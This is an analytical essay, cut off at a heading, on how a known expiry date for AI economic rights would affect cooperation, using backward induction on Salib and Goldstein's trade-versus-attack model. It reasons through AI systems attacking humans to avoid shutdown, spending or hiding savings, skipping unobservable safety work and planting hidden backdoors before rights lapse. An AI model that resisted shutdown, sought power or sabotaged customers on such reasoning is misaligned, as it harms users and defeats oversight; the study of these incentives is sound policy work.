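# Endgame defection when AI economic rights have a known expiry date

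## What are expiring economic rights for AI systems, and why would anyone want them?

Expiring economic rights would give an AI system the legal power to make contracts, own property and sue in its own name, and would end on a set date or under a set rule. Until the rights expired, an AI system that had them (an AI holder) could sell its work, keep the money, and sue a customer who refused to pay.

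Legal scholars have proposed economic rights for AI systems as a way to keep the peace between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. The expiry date is borrowed from the ordinary practice of passing a law for some years and then deciding whether to keep it. Adding an expiry date to the rights raises a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Partners who cooperate because they expect to meet again may stop once they know which meeting is the last.

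### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make the fullest argument for the rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article. They start from present law, under which an AI company owns its systems and may delete or retrain them at will. A system whose goals only partly match the company's is worth less to it than a replacement that matches better, so the company has a reason to switch the system off, and courts and police would side with the company. A system able to foresee this has a reason to resist or to act first. Each side then does best by disabling the other, though both would be better off if neither tried. Salib and Goldstein call such a move an attack, a term that covers shutdown and retraining by humans as well as any attempt by AI systems to disempower or destroy humanity.

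An agreement between humans and AI systems to leave each other alone would be unenforceable. If one side broke it and won, no court would remain to hear a complaint, and the other side might not survive to make one. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would help much on its own. Such a right moves value from humans to AI systems, so the systems would expect humans to withdraw it as soon as humans stood to gain from doing so.

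The proposed remedy is ordinary trade. An AI system needs computing power for almost anything it might want, and humans own the computers. Humans want things an AI system could provide, such as a new vaccine. A trade of that size is small enough for a court to enforce, and it leaves both sides richer and able to trade again. An attack wins whatever the other side has now but ends all further trade, so if enough trade lies ahead, either side gains more by continuing to trade.

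The right to contract is the most important right in this scheme. Property rights and the right to sue for wrongful injury (tort) support it. A bargain is worthless to an AI system if anyone may seize the proceeds, and a human who could legally wreck the system could use that threat to force it into a bargain. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights such as voting. They think that rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy would probably make humans less safe.

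Salib and Goldstein propose these rights only for AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are moderately powerful. Humans can reliably control weaker systems, which the article says include those of early 2026. A much stronger system could overrun humanity at little risk to itself and might need nothing from humans. In the wide range between these extremes, a fight would be dangerous for both sides, and the law might determine whether one happens. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights by the time the first system enters that range, and preferably well before.

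None of this depends on whether AI systems are conscious. Salib and Goldstein are explicit that the argument needs only systems that follow incentives in pursuit of their goals, and they point out that behaviour, unlike consciousness, is open to direct observation. That matters for the expiry question too. If the rights are a safety device, then ending them is a decision about whether the device works, and the main cost to count is what the ending does to everyone's behaviour. (If AI systems turned out to have interests of their own that matter morally, there would be a further cost, and the article allows for that possibility.)

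The argument depends on humans continuing to have something worth selling to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think they could long after AI systems outperform people at every task, because a system's time may become too valuable to spend on less valuable work. But they accept that if human labour and resources lose all value to AI systems, the rights will no longer protect anyone.

### Where the law stands

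No jurisdiction appears to grant these rights to an AI system in its own name, and several have ruled them out. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Tennessee's ban is the newest, and the governor signed it in the spring of 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). In September a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would do the same (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

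Delaware, where most US companies incorporate, may go the other way. In July 2026 its Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai, a technology firm, jointly proposed an "artificial intelligence company". *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan in which an AI agent would run the company's daily affairs inside a supervised trial scheme. At the agent's direction, the company could hold property, take on obligations, sue and be sued. This is the closest official proposal to what Salib and Goldstein want, though the rights would belong to the company, which must have one human or corporate member. Stan also notes that the Secretary of State would administer the scheme, while the chief executive runs the firm building it.

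*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) also relies on company law. AI systems would act through operating companies inside holding companies that humans control, and the arrangement is meant to be reversible. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in preparation.

Nobody seems to have published a scheme in which an AI system's economic rights end on a date fixed in advance, as opposed to being reversible. The closest is *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025), which describes deals in which AI systems promise to be safe and useful for a fixed period, 2026 to 2028 in the example. Humans promise to compensate them later, after checking that the systems kept their word and would spend the proceeds acceptably. Nardo doubts that legal rights for AI systems are desirable or could arrive in time, so under the proposal trusted people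 contract with the AI company on the systems' behalf.

In Nardo's deal, the AI system is rewarded after its service ends, so it still has something to lose on its last day of service. When rights expire, by contrast, the system loses its power to collect what it is owed. Because of this difference, working out how AI rights holders and humans would behave under an expiry date requires combining Salib and Goldstein's case for the rights, the practice of temporary legislation, and the theory of games with a known last round.

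### The case for an end date

A sunset clause makes a law lapse unless the legislature passes it again. Tony Rost makes the general case for such clauses in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He criticizes the state bans on AI personhood, none of which has a sunset clause. He observes that a mistaken ban would read exactly like a correct one and would contain no means of correcting the mistake. He suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have included a ten-year sunset, the tool Congress uses for the PATRIOT Act, or at least required a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed.

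Rost was writing about laws that refuse rights, but the reasoning applies equally to laws that grant them. A legislature that gave AI systems the power to own property would know no more about what those systems would be like in ten years than one that withheld it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a widely held view that societies should put off lasting commitments until they understand much more about a world with very advanced AI. But some valuable bargains are available only early, while the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought discusses a division of resources between great powers, and mentions an expiry date as one way to make such a bargain more modest. A legislature could use the same compromise for AI rights by granting them early but for a limited time.

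Lawmakers also have a specific risk to watch for, because Salib and Goldstein describe how their own proposal could go wrong. A moderately powerful system receives rights, earns money, and uses it to gain power until it no longer needs or fears humans. Then it attacks and defeats humans who might have won an earlier fight. To prevent this, they propose regulation and investment in human defences and skills. An end date would add a point at which somebody has to check how far the process has gone.

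Some opponents think that granting the rights at all would be a grave mistake. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. Other critics fear that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law would still permit a mandatory off-switch, meaning a reversible suspension that stores the system's state, subject to periodic or continual safety review. They are discussing a right to go on existing, which is more serious than a right to own a bank account. If that right can coexist with regular review, economic rights probably can too. A legislature that cannot tell which camp is right may like the idea of rights that expire automatically.

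I expect legislators would be most persuaded to set an expiry date by an objection that Salib and Goldstein raise to their own proposal. They write that granting rights too early might create a "point of no return", because AI holders would become part of everyday economic life and humans might then find it very hard to agree to take the rights away. Salib and Goldstein think this worry is overstated. They say humans would most likely want to withdraw the rights because some AI systems had done something very frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power, and that people would then unite quickly enough. Since the rights exist to protect human safety, overriding them for safety would also carry lower moral stakes than overriding a human being's rights.

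That answer is persuasive for sudden disasters but much weaker for slow ones. In the gradual enrichment scenario, nothing frightening happens until it is too late to respond, and every bank, supplier and customer that deals with AI holders has a reason to leave things as they are. A sunset clause shifts the burden to supporters of the rights, because the rights end unless they win a vote.

An end date also has drawbacks. Salib and Goldstein favour early rights partly as a signal: humans show that they mean to cooperate later by paying weak AI systems for work they could simply have extracted. Rights that expire send a weaker signal. Salib and Goldstein also explain why AI systems would distrust a bare right not to be deleted, and suggest modelling the expected betrayal as a series of peaceful games followed by a final one in which attacking is advantageous. A fixed end date comes uncomfortably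 close to establishing that final game by law.

### The goods game

The simplest trade in Salib and Goldstein's article, which they call the goods game, can illustrate why a last round matters. A seller chooses whether to deliver and a buyer chooses whether to pay, with no court to enforce the deal. Each cell of the table lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Seller does not deliver | Seller delivers |
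|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not pay | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Buyer pays | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 3 by paying and 5 by keeping both the goods and the money. If the seller does not deliver, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by keeping the money. The buyer does better by not paying in either case, and the seller likewise does better by not delivering, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (breaking the cooperative arrangement for private advantage) whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

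Contract law changes the payoffs. In the article's illustration, if one party cheats and the other sues, damages and legal costs leave each with 2. Cheating an honest partner now brings 2, while honesty brings 3, so both perform. Economic rights would give an AI holder this protection, and their expiry would remove it. If an AI holder delivers the day before its rights lapse and payment is due the day after, the payoffs in the table above apply again unless the law preserves its earlier claims.

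Cooperation can also survive without a court. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice over several rounds, so a player who defects in one round can lose the other's cooperation in later ones. Both courts and the risk of losing future cooperation would support small contracts between humans and AI holders, but only that risk supports a promise not to attack.

Theorists use backward induction to work out what rational players will do when they know the number of rounds. They solve the last round first, then use that answer to solve the round before it, and so on back to the first.

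### Four ways for the rights to end

A legislature can make the rights temporary in several ways, which differ in what each side knows about their expiry.

Under a *fixed sunset*, the rights end on a date known from the start, say the last day of 2036, unless a new law extends them. Rost has this kind of clause in mind. Under *stochastic renewal*, chance decides whether the rights continue, at odds that everyone knows. For example, a public draw each year might give the rights a nine in ten chance of continuing. With yearly rounds, the continuation probability (the chance that another round follows this one) would then be 0.9.

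Under a *rolling term*, the end date moves forward a year every year until someone gives notice, so the rights always have the same time left, say five years. After notice, the date stops moving and the rights end about five years later. This time between learning that the rights will end and when they end is the notice period. Under *automatic extension*, the rights renew by default, perhaps every ten years, and end only if the legislature decides to end them.

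If the legislature does nothing, a fixed sunset ends the rights and automatic extension prolongs them, so a legislator worried about a point of no return will prefer the sunset. The drawback is that both sides then know from the first day exactly when their last trade will be. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that peaceful trade is an equilibrium in their model only if the number of rounds is not set in advance. If neither side has a reason to cooperate on the last day, and both know it, then neither has a reason to cooperate on the day before.

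## How does a known last day undo cooperation on the first day?

Suppose a buyer and a seller play the goods game ten times, with no court to enforce their deals, and both know the tenth round is the last. As before, a player who cheats an honest partner earns 5 and the partner earns 0. If both are honest, each earns 3, and if both cheat, each earns 1. Ten honest rounds would therefore earn each of them 30.

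### Ten rounds, solved backwards

The reasoning starts with round ten, the last round. The players have no later round in which to punish a cheat or reward an honest partner, so they face a single prisoner's dilemma. Both defect and get 1.

In round nine, both players can foresee that they will cheat in round ten and get 1 each, whatever they do now, so they can add 1 to every payoff. Cheating then brings a total of 6 instead of 4 against an honest partner, or 2 instead of 1 against a cheat. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change which is larger, so both cheat again. In round eight the amount to add is 2. By round one it is 9, and cheating brings 14 instead of 12 against an honest partner, or 10 instead of 9 against a cheat. The players therefore cheat in all ten rounds and finish with 10 each, a third of the 30 they could have had by staying honest.

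The threat to stop cooperating with a cheat is empty here, since the partner will defect tomorrow whatever happens today.

Cooperation also collapses if we start with both players cooperating in every round and look for ways either could do better. Suppose both plan to be honest until a certain round and defect from then on, or earlier if the other defects first.

| Both plan to defect from | Each gets | A player who switches to one round earlier gets |
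|---|---|---|
| never | 30 | 32 |
| round 10 | 28 | 30 |
| round 9 | 26 | 28 |
| round 8 | 24 | 26 |
| round 2 | 12 | 14 |
| round 1 | 10 | (no earlier round) |

The first player to start defecting a round earlier gains 2. Once the other does the same, both are 2 worse off than before either moved, and both are tempted to defect one round earlier still. A longer game only increases the loss. Over a hundred rounds, each player would end up with 100 instead of the 300 they could have had by cooperating.

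The players must assume more about each other's reasoning the further back the argument goes. In round ten, a player needs to know only its own payoffs. In round nine, it must also expect its partner to reason correctly about round ten, and in round eight it must expect the partner to expect the same of it. By round one, the players need nine layers of such expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a large literature on what happens when one of these expectations fails, and most of the known ways to keep cooperation from unravelling begin with such a failure.

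### Where the argument comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a two-step version in David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. The farmer with the later crop refuses to help with the earlier harvest, because the neighbour would have no reason to return the favour once that crop was in, and so both lose their harvests.

The modern discussion began in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The players cooperated more often than the theory predicted, which Flood and Dresher took as evidence against the idea that people choose equilibrium strategies. John Nash, who had invented the idea, disagreed. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reprints his comment, in which he pointed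 out that the hundred rounds were really one large game whose only true equilibrium was still constant defection. But in a game with "an indeterminate stop point", it would be an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defected, and then defect for ever. The effect of an expiry date depends on this distinction between a known and an indeterminate end.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out the backward argument in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, but they found its conclusion hard to accept as advice. Raiffa had tried the game informally in the early 1950s, and even players with some training had not followed the argument.

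The economist Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) that the same reasoning defeats threats as well as promises. In his example, a chain has a shop in each of twenty towns, and in one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would hurt both, but the chain would like to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, opens. A fight in the nineteenth town would therefore frighten nobody either, and the same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because the logic seemed sound but the behaviour it recommended seemed implausible.

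Selten also introduced subgame perfection, the standard that theorists now apply to such games. It requires each player's plan to be a best reply at every point the game could reach. A Nash equilibrium is less strict because it requires players to choose well only along the path that play actually takes, so it can include promises and threats that nobody would carry out. When the number of rounds is known, the only subgame-perfect pair of plans in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is for both players to always defect.

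### The trade model

Courts can deter cheating in the goods game, so Salib and Goldstein build their main model around the temptation to attack. In each round, humans and AI systems choose between an ordinary enforceable trade, worth 3 to each side, and an attack. The game continues until either side attacks.

The table lists the AI side's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
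| AI side attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI side trades | 0, 5,000 | 3, 3, then another round |

The large numbers come from what Salib and Goldstein call the state of nature, the situation under present law, in which AI systems have no rights. They assume that a lone attacker captures a great deal, that attacking first is better than defending, and that a war started by both sides destroys more than a one-sided attack. If the two sides left each other alone, each would have 3,000. Without trade, that peace cannot last, because either side could raise its 3,000 to 5,000 by attacking.

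A single trade earns far less than 5,000, the most an attack could bring, but after 1,667 rounds of trade each side has earned 5,001. Salib told Filan in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP that the sensible course is to trade and "keep doing that as long as you can expect to keep doing it".

Salib and Goldstein stress that the numbers are schematic. The numbers also leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only if the players are very patient. If each side values the next round's gains 0.06% less than this round's, the total value of trading for ever is 3 ÷ 0.0006, or exactly 5,000. With any heavier discount, no number of rounds is enough. If rounds are daily, a 0.06% discount per round is about 20% a year. An AI system that expected its owner to replace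 it within months could easily discount future gains more heavily than that.

Salib and Goldstein state in footnote 237 the condition that nobody sets the number of rounds in advance. They think this is a reasonable way to model the future because human work may keep its value for a very long time. Even if they are right about that, a fixed sunset would end legally protected trade on a known day.

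### Adding an end date

Salib and Goldstein do not work out how a known end date would change these payoffs, but the calculation is short. In the first case, both sides keep what they have earned from past trades, and an attacker adds the proceeds of the attack to those earnings.

In the last round, neither side's choice can change its past earnings, so only that round's payoffs matter. If the other side trades, attacking earns 5,000 and trading earns 3. If the other side attacks, attacking earns 1,000 and trading earns nothing. Attacking earns more in either case, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000.

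One round earlier, a side that trades peacefully can expect 3 now and 1,000 from the war in the next round, or 1,003 in total. If it attacks while its partner is still trading, it gets 5,000. If its partner attacks, attacking back again gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. So both sides attack in this round too. Every earlier round offers the same choice between 1,003 and 5,000, so humans and AI holders attack each other on the day the rights begin.

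The backward argument holds however far away the end is. With a million rounds ahead, peaceful trade would earn each side 3 million, yet by this argument each still ends up with 1,000. A side can collect the 3 million only if its partner keeps trading to the end, and on these payoffs the partner will not, so a side that defects for the sake of 5,000 is not giving up 3 million.

The argument holds even if no one plans an attack for the final day of the rights. Once the rights lapse, both sides are back in the state of nature, where each does best by attacking and each gets 1,000. On the last day before that, the choice is therefore again between 1,003 and 5,000.

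In the model, war moves back to the beginning because a surprise attack is worth five times as much as an even fight. If a surprise attack were worth less than 1,003, a side would do better to take its 3, wait, and fight in the last round along with everyone else.

Salib and Goldstein use a known final round themselves in footnote 199, which models a bare right not to be deleted. The model has a series of protected rounds followed by one round in the state of nature, and they say the result is mutual attack. During the protected rounds, humans make the AI system work mostly for them but stop short of destroying it. The system gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling.

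The final round of that game ends in war, but with these numbers war need not start any earlier. If payoffs accumulate across rounds, a system that obeys now and fights at the end gets 2,500, while one that rebels now gets 1,000, so the system waits. If the final war wipes out everything earned before it, the system finishes with 1,000 either way and loses nothing by rebelling early. The footnote's conclusion therefore depends on this second assumption. In the trade model, by contrast, peace can last if an attack wipes out past earnings, but breaks down at once if they survive.

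### How three rounds can be enough

The appendix to *AI Rights for Human Safety* contains a game of exactly three rounds in which both sides cooperate throughout, which appears to contradict the article's footnote 237.

Salib and Goldstein shrink the payoffs for this example so they can draw the whole game. Each round of mutual cooperation adds 4 to each side's total, and each round of mutual cheating adds 1. An attack ends the game permanently. A side that attacks alone gets 10, and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2.

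In a three-round game, two sides that have cooperated twice enter the last round with 8 each. If they cooperate again, each finishes with 12. A side that attacks instead loses the 8 it had earned and finishes with a total of 10. Neither side therefore gains by attacking a peaceful partner, even though both know that the game is about to end. Working backwards, they also cooperate in the second round and in the first.

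If both sides keep their past earnings, cooperation fails in the same game. In the third round, a side would finish with 8 + 10 = 18 by attacking and 12 by cooperating, so both attack. In the second round, a side would finish with 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 if it traded once more before that war, and 14 if it attacked immediately. In the first round, the totals would be 6 for trading and 10 for attacking. Both sides therefore attack in the first round and get 2 each.

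The main model uses the payoff rule from the appendix, where Salib and Goldstein write that after an attack the players' "total payoff is as shown in the matrix". An attacker therefore swaps its past earnings for the 5,000. Under this rule, a known end date does not undermine cooperation if it is at least 1,667 rounds away when trade begins. A side that trades to the end earns 3 per round, for a total of at least 5,001, while a side that attacks a peaceful partner ends up with 5,000 whichever round it attacks in, so attacking is no more tempting on the last day than on the first. Footnote 237 is therefore stricter than the rule requires, though it is correct for the usual repeated game, in which players keep what they have won.

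The appendix also shows a danger of making attackers forfeit their past earnings. If both sides cheat in the first round, each can reach at most 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 by the end without attacking, which is less than the 10 from an attack. Both therefore attack, because a side that has earned little and expects to earn little more has little to lose.

### Peace as the riskier choice

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when an attack forfeits everything, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare their game to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each would rather chase a hare than wait for a partner who may not come.

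They argue that cooperation is nevertheless the rational choice, partly because it is risk-dominant. In a two-way choice like this one, where both sides have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant option is the one that does better for a player who thinks the other side equally likely to do either thing. An equivalent test compares two mistakes. Attacking a side that would have traded for all *N* rounds costs 3*N* − 5,000. Trading with a side that attacks costs 1,000, the amount one could have had by fighting. Trade is the less risky choice only if the first cost is larger:

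3*N* − 5,000 > 1,000, which means *N* > 2,000.

Between 1,667 and 2,000 rounds, peace is possible but attacking is safer. Near 1,667 rounds, a side would need extraordinary trust in its partner to choose peace. The table shows how confident a side would need to be that its partner will stay peaceful for trade to be the better choice, still assuming that attackers forfeit their past earnings.

| Total rounds | Earnings from trading to the end | Confidence needed |
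|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.8% |

At 1,667 rounds, trade beats a successful attack by only one point, so even a one in five hundred chance of betrayal makes attack the better choice. A legislature that based the expiry date on this figure would leave no margin for suspicion.

The three-round example does not pass the test either. Salib and Goldstein call cooperation there the "unique risk-dominant" equilibrium, but a player loses 2 by wrongly attacking a peaceful partner (12 − 10) and also loses 2 by wrongly trusting an attacker (2 − 0). The two options are therefore tied, each worth 6 if the partner is equally likely to cooperate or attack. There is still a separate reason to expect cooperation, since it gives each side 12, compared with 2 under mutual attack. A fourth round would also have broken the tie by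 raising the loss from the first mistake to 6. The error matters when a law limits the number of rounds, but it has little effect on their larger argument, in which they expect the gains from trade to become enormous.

### Would an attacker lose what it had earned?

In this model, the effect of a fixed sunset depends on what happens to past earnings when somebody attacks, and that will vary with the kind of holding.

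Defecting doesn't forfeit gains that a party has already used or learned, so the assumption that past earnings are kept is clearly right for those gains. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, and which sells its services to pay for computing time. Whatever the system does next, it has still discovered the primes it found. Similarly, humans who have bought a vaccine formula from an AI holder still have the formula after they shut the seller down.

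Durable property is more exposed to war, which ruins factories and power stations. Salib and Goldstein note that a losing side may also destroy its own resources to keep them from the winner. In one illustration, they assume that a war between humans and AI systems would destroy 20% of all resources. An attacker could also lose everything if its attack fails, so with a one in ten chance of failure, it would lose a tenth of its past earnings on average.

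Partial losses like these can still deter an attack, but only after many more rounds of trade. An attack is most tempting on the last day, when no further trade is at stake. The next table shows how many rounds there must be in total for peace to be worth more than an attack even on that day, if the attack still brings 5,000.

| Share of past earnings an attacker loses | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
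| all | 1,667 |
| half | 3,333 |
| a fifth | 8,330 |
| a tenth | 16,658 |
| none | no number is enough |

Even these figures understate the incentive to attack, because they fix the prize at 5,000 however rich the two sides become. Salib and Goldstein say the survivor takes all the resources the conflict has not consumed. After years of trade, those resources would include the other side's earnings. If each side had earned the same amount, and an attack destroyed a fifth of it, a winner who kept the rest would have 1.6 times its own past earnings, plus the original prize. The last day would therefore be more dangerous the longer the two sides had traded.

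Forfeiture is most plausible for money. An AI holder's bank balance is worth something only while banks honour it and people accept payment from it. Overthrowing the humans who run that system would probably destroy the AI holder's savings, and a court would confiscate them if the attempt failed. An AI holder that kept most of its earnings as bank deposits, shares and unpaid invoices would be close to the situation in the appendix.

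Humans would keep their savings if they shut down every AI holder on the last day, because their own banks and courts would survive. This asymmetry is enough to make cooperation unravel again. Humans would gain by attacking in the last round, as in the first calculation, and AI holders that foresaw this would attack too, since they would lose everything as victims. In the round before, humans would again compare 1,003 with 5,000. Forfeiture can keep the peace up to a known date only if both sides are at risk of it.

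The expiry may also remove the risk on the AI side. If an AI holder's property rights lapse together with its right to contract, the company that owns the system can take whatever the system has saved. The AI holder then loses its savings whether or not it attacks, so the threat of losing them no longer gives it a reason to stay peaceful. A legislature that relied on forfeiture to restrain AI holders on the last day would have to let them keep their property afterwards.

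## What would AI holders and humans each do as the date approached?

An attack is the most extreme way to defect, but long before anyone considered one, AI holders and their customers would face smaller decisions about whether to lend, pay, save or be careful. An expiry date would change some of these decisions years ahead and not affect others until the last day.

### Trade that stays safe

A sale that a court will enforce is as safe on the last day of the rights as on the first. In Salib and Goldstein's goods game, contract law makes performing the contract the better choice whatever the other party does, even if the two will never meet again.

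This is true only while the injured party can still get to court. If a seller delivers on the last morning and learns that afternoon that the buyer will not pay, the seller has no time to sue. The two could exchange goods and money at the same moment, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this severely limits the deals people can make. For example, AI systems most need computing time, and nobody can hand over a month of it in an instant, so either the buyer or the provider has to go first and trust the other.

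If a lawsuit takes nine months and unfinished claims lapse with the rights, legal protection ends nine months before the rights do.

### Credit goes first

Lending would decline first because loans involve the longest promises. A bank that lends to an AI holder for ten years needs the holder to own property and be answerable in court for all ten. An AI holder that sells on credit needs to be able to sue until the customer has paid.

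Shorter loans are a poor substitute for longer ones because they require larger yearly repayments. Suppose an AI holder borrows $100 million at 5% interest to buy computers that will earn $15 million a year for a long time. Equal yearly repayments would be about $13 million over ten years but $17.3 million over seven, which is more than the computers earn. The loan has to run for at least 8.3 years, so under a ten-year sunset the holder would have to borrow within the first 20 months. A lender who could seize and resell the computers might agree to a later loan, so loans secured on equipment would remain available closer to the expiry date than loans that rely on future earnings.

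Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition took everything its victims owned. Creditors could not recover money from a merchant in the Inquisition's prisons, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants. Those lenders did not know whom the Inquisition would arrest next, whereas lenders facing a fixed sunset on AI rights would know the date and could keep making short loans until close to the end.

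### A two-year contract signed eighteen months before expiry

Suppose the rights end on the last day of 2036. On 1 July 2035, an AI holder agrees to a two-year contract to check drug-safety data for a manufacturer. Each month's work costs the holder $70,000, sells for $100,000 and is worth $130,000 to the manufacturer, so each side gains $30,000 a month. The manufacturer pays two months after each delivery. As before, a lawsuit takes nine months, and any unfinished claim lapses when the rights end.

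The last six months of the contract fall after the expiry, when the holder cannot enforce payment. Most of the first eighteen months are unprotected too. Payment for month 7 falls due at the end of month 9, which leaves just enough time to win a judgment, but payment for month 8 falls due a month later, which is too late. By then the manufacturer owes for three months' work. If it refuses to pay, it keeps $300,000 and gives up eight more months of trade, worth $240,000 to it. It therefore gains $60,000 by refusing, even if the holder would have worked faithfully until the last day.

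The holder can foresee this and ask for different terms.

| Payment terms | Last month a court protects | Most that one side can lose after that |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after delivery | 7 | $300,000 (AI holder) |
| A month in advance | 9 | $100,000 (manufacturer) |
| Every day, on delivery | 9 | about $3,300 (AI holder) |

Strict backward induction would still undo the daily arrangement from the last day back to month 9. But the holder would risk only $3,300 to find out whether the manufacturer reasons that way.

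Daily payment does not suit work that needs a large upfront investment. If the holder had to spend $240,000 preparing for this customer, it would earn only $210,000 in the seven months that a court protects under the original terms. The manufacturer could pay for the preparation on signing, when there is still time for a court to order a refund. The two would probably end up with an eighteen-month contract, a set-up fee and daily payments. They would lose a joint gain of $60,000 for each of the six missing months, or $360,000 in total, which is 30% of the $1.2 million that the full contract would have been worth to them after the cost of preparation.

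### Liability with nothing left to lose

The threat of damages deters only those who have something to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who faces liability for $100,000 will treat it as liability for $30,000.

Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of that accident from 10% to 5%. It would save the victims $5,000 on average, so it is worth taking. But it would save the person with $30,000 only $1,500, so that person skips it. In Shavell's model, parties with few enough assets take no care under strict liability, the rule that makes them pay for any harm they cause. They also have less reason to insure. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that they could never have paid.

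An AI holder close to expiry could be rich and still have no financial reason to take precautions. If its property will pass to the company that owns it, a judgment after the date would take only what it was about to lose anyway, so the precaution would save it nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from defendants who disappear, and an AI holder whose rights had lapsed could be both.

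This matters for safety because Salib and Goldstein rely on penalties to keep AI holders from becoming too powerful. They suggest forbidding AI holders from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons. They argue that such duties become enforceable because an AI system with money and customers has something to lose. A system that already expects humans to switch it off has little to fear from a fine. As the expiry date approached, the penalties would become less effective just as AI holders gained a reason to seek power.

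One remedy Shavell considers is compulsory insurance, which works well if the insurer can observe how careful its client is and set the premium accordingly. AI holders might be easier to observe than people if they had to log how they use computing power, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. If the insurer cannot observe care, full insurance makes matters worse because it removes the client's reason to be careful. Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out poorer parties who ought to take part. A minimum would also do little about assets that will disappear on a known date.

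Making the company that owns the AI system liable looks more promising, because the company will still exist after the expiry and may inherit the system's property. But Shavell notes that making another party liable reduces risk only to the extent that this party can control what the injurer does, and economic rights are meant to give AI holders some independence from their owners.

### Spending the savings

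An AI holder that expects to lose its savings has good reason to spend them first. For example, a system that wanted only to discover prime numbers would buy computing time until its money ran out. Its goal would be harmless, but the spending would leave nothing for creditors or accident victims to collect.

Other AI holders might move their money to a sympathetic person, or to a country where their rights continued. A legislature could let courts reverse gifts made in the last two years before the rights expired, but AI holders would then have a reason to make those gifts in the year before that.

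An AI holder would also invest less in assets it could not sell before the date. For example, it would stop acquiring detailed knowledge of one customer's business once too little time remained to profit from it. It would still have a reason to buy computers and develop patents, since it could sell those before the date. It would also have little reason to maintain equipment that was about to become someone else's.

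### Work that no court can judge

Courts are poor at judging some kinds of quality. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, give the taste of a hamburger as an example. They ask when a firm will keep a promise about such quality if its customers' only remedy is to stop buying. They answer that customers must pay a premium, a price far enough above the firm's costs that it would lose more profit on future sales than it would gain by cheating once. They compare the premium to "protection money".

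An AI holder that writes software could be in this position. The customer can see that the program runs, but not how hard the holder searched for security flaws. Suppose the customer pays a premium of $20,000 a year, and skipping the search saves the holder $50,000, but the customer finds out a year later and leaves. A holder with many years ahead of it will do the search, but one with only two more years of premiums to lose will skip it, because those premiums total $40,000, less than the search would cost.

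Klein and Leffler show in a footnote that no premium is large enough to solve the problem if both sides know which period is the last. In that period the firm will supply the lowest quality it can get away with, so customers refuse to pay for anything better. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, so the arrangement fails from the first.

They add that a premium may still work if customers know that the firm will close one day but don't know of any date by which it will have closed. Some customers will buy in the firm's last period and get poor quality, but buying can still be worthwhile on average.

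*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980), which Klein and Leffler cite on this point, gives the rule for agreements that no outsider polices. A party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping is greater than the expected present value of its gains from continuing. On a known last day, continuing is worth nothing, so any gain from stopping is enough to make a party stop. If the end is uncertain, continuing always has some value.

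A fixed expiry date would therefore do the most damage in the cases where courts are least able to help. Poor work might only be careless, but an AI holder could also leave itself a hidden way back into a customer's computers. The holder would lose its business if the customer found this early, but not if the customer found it after the expiry, when the business would already have ended.

### How humans would take advantage

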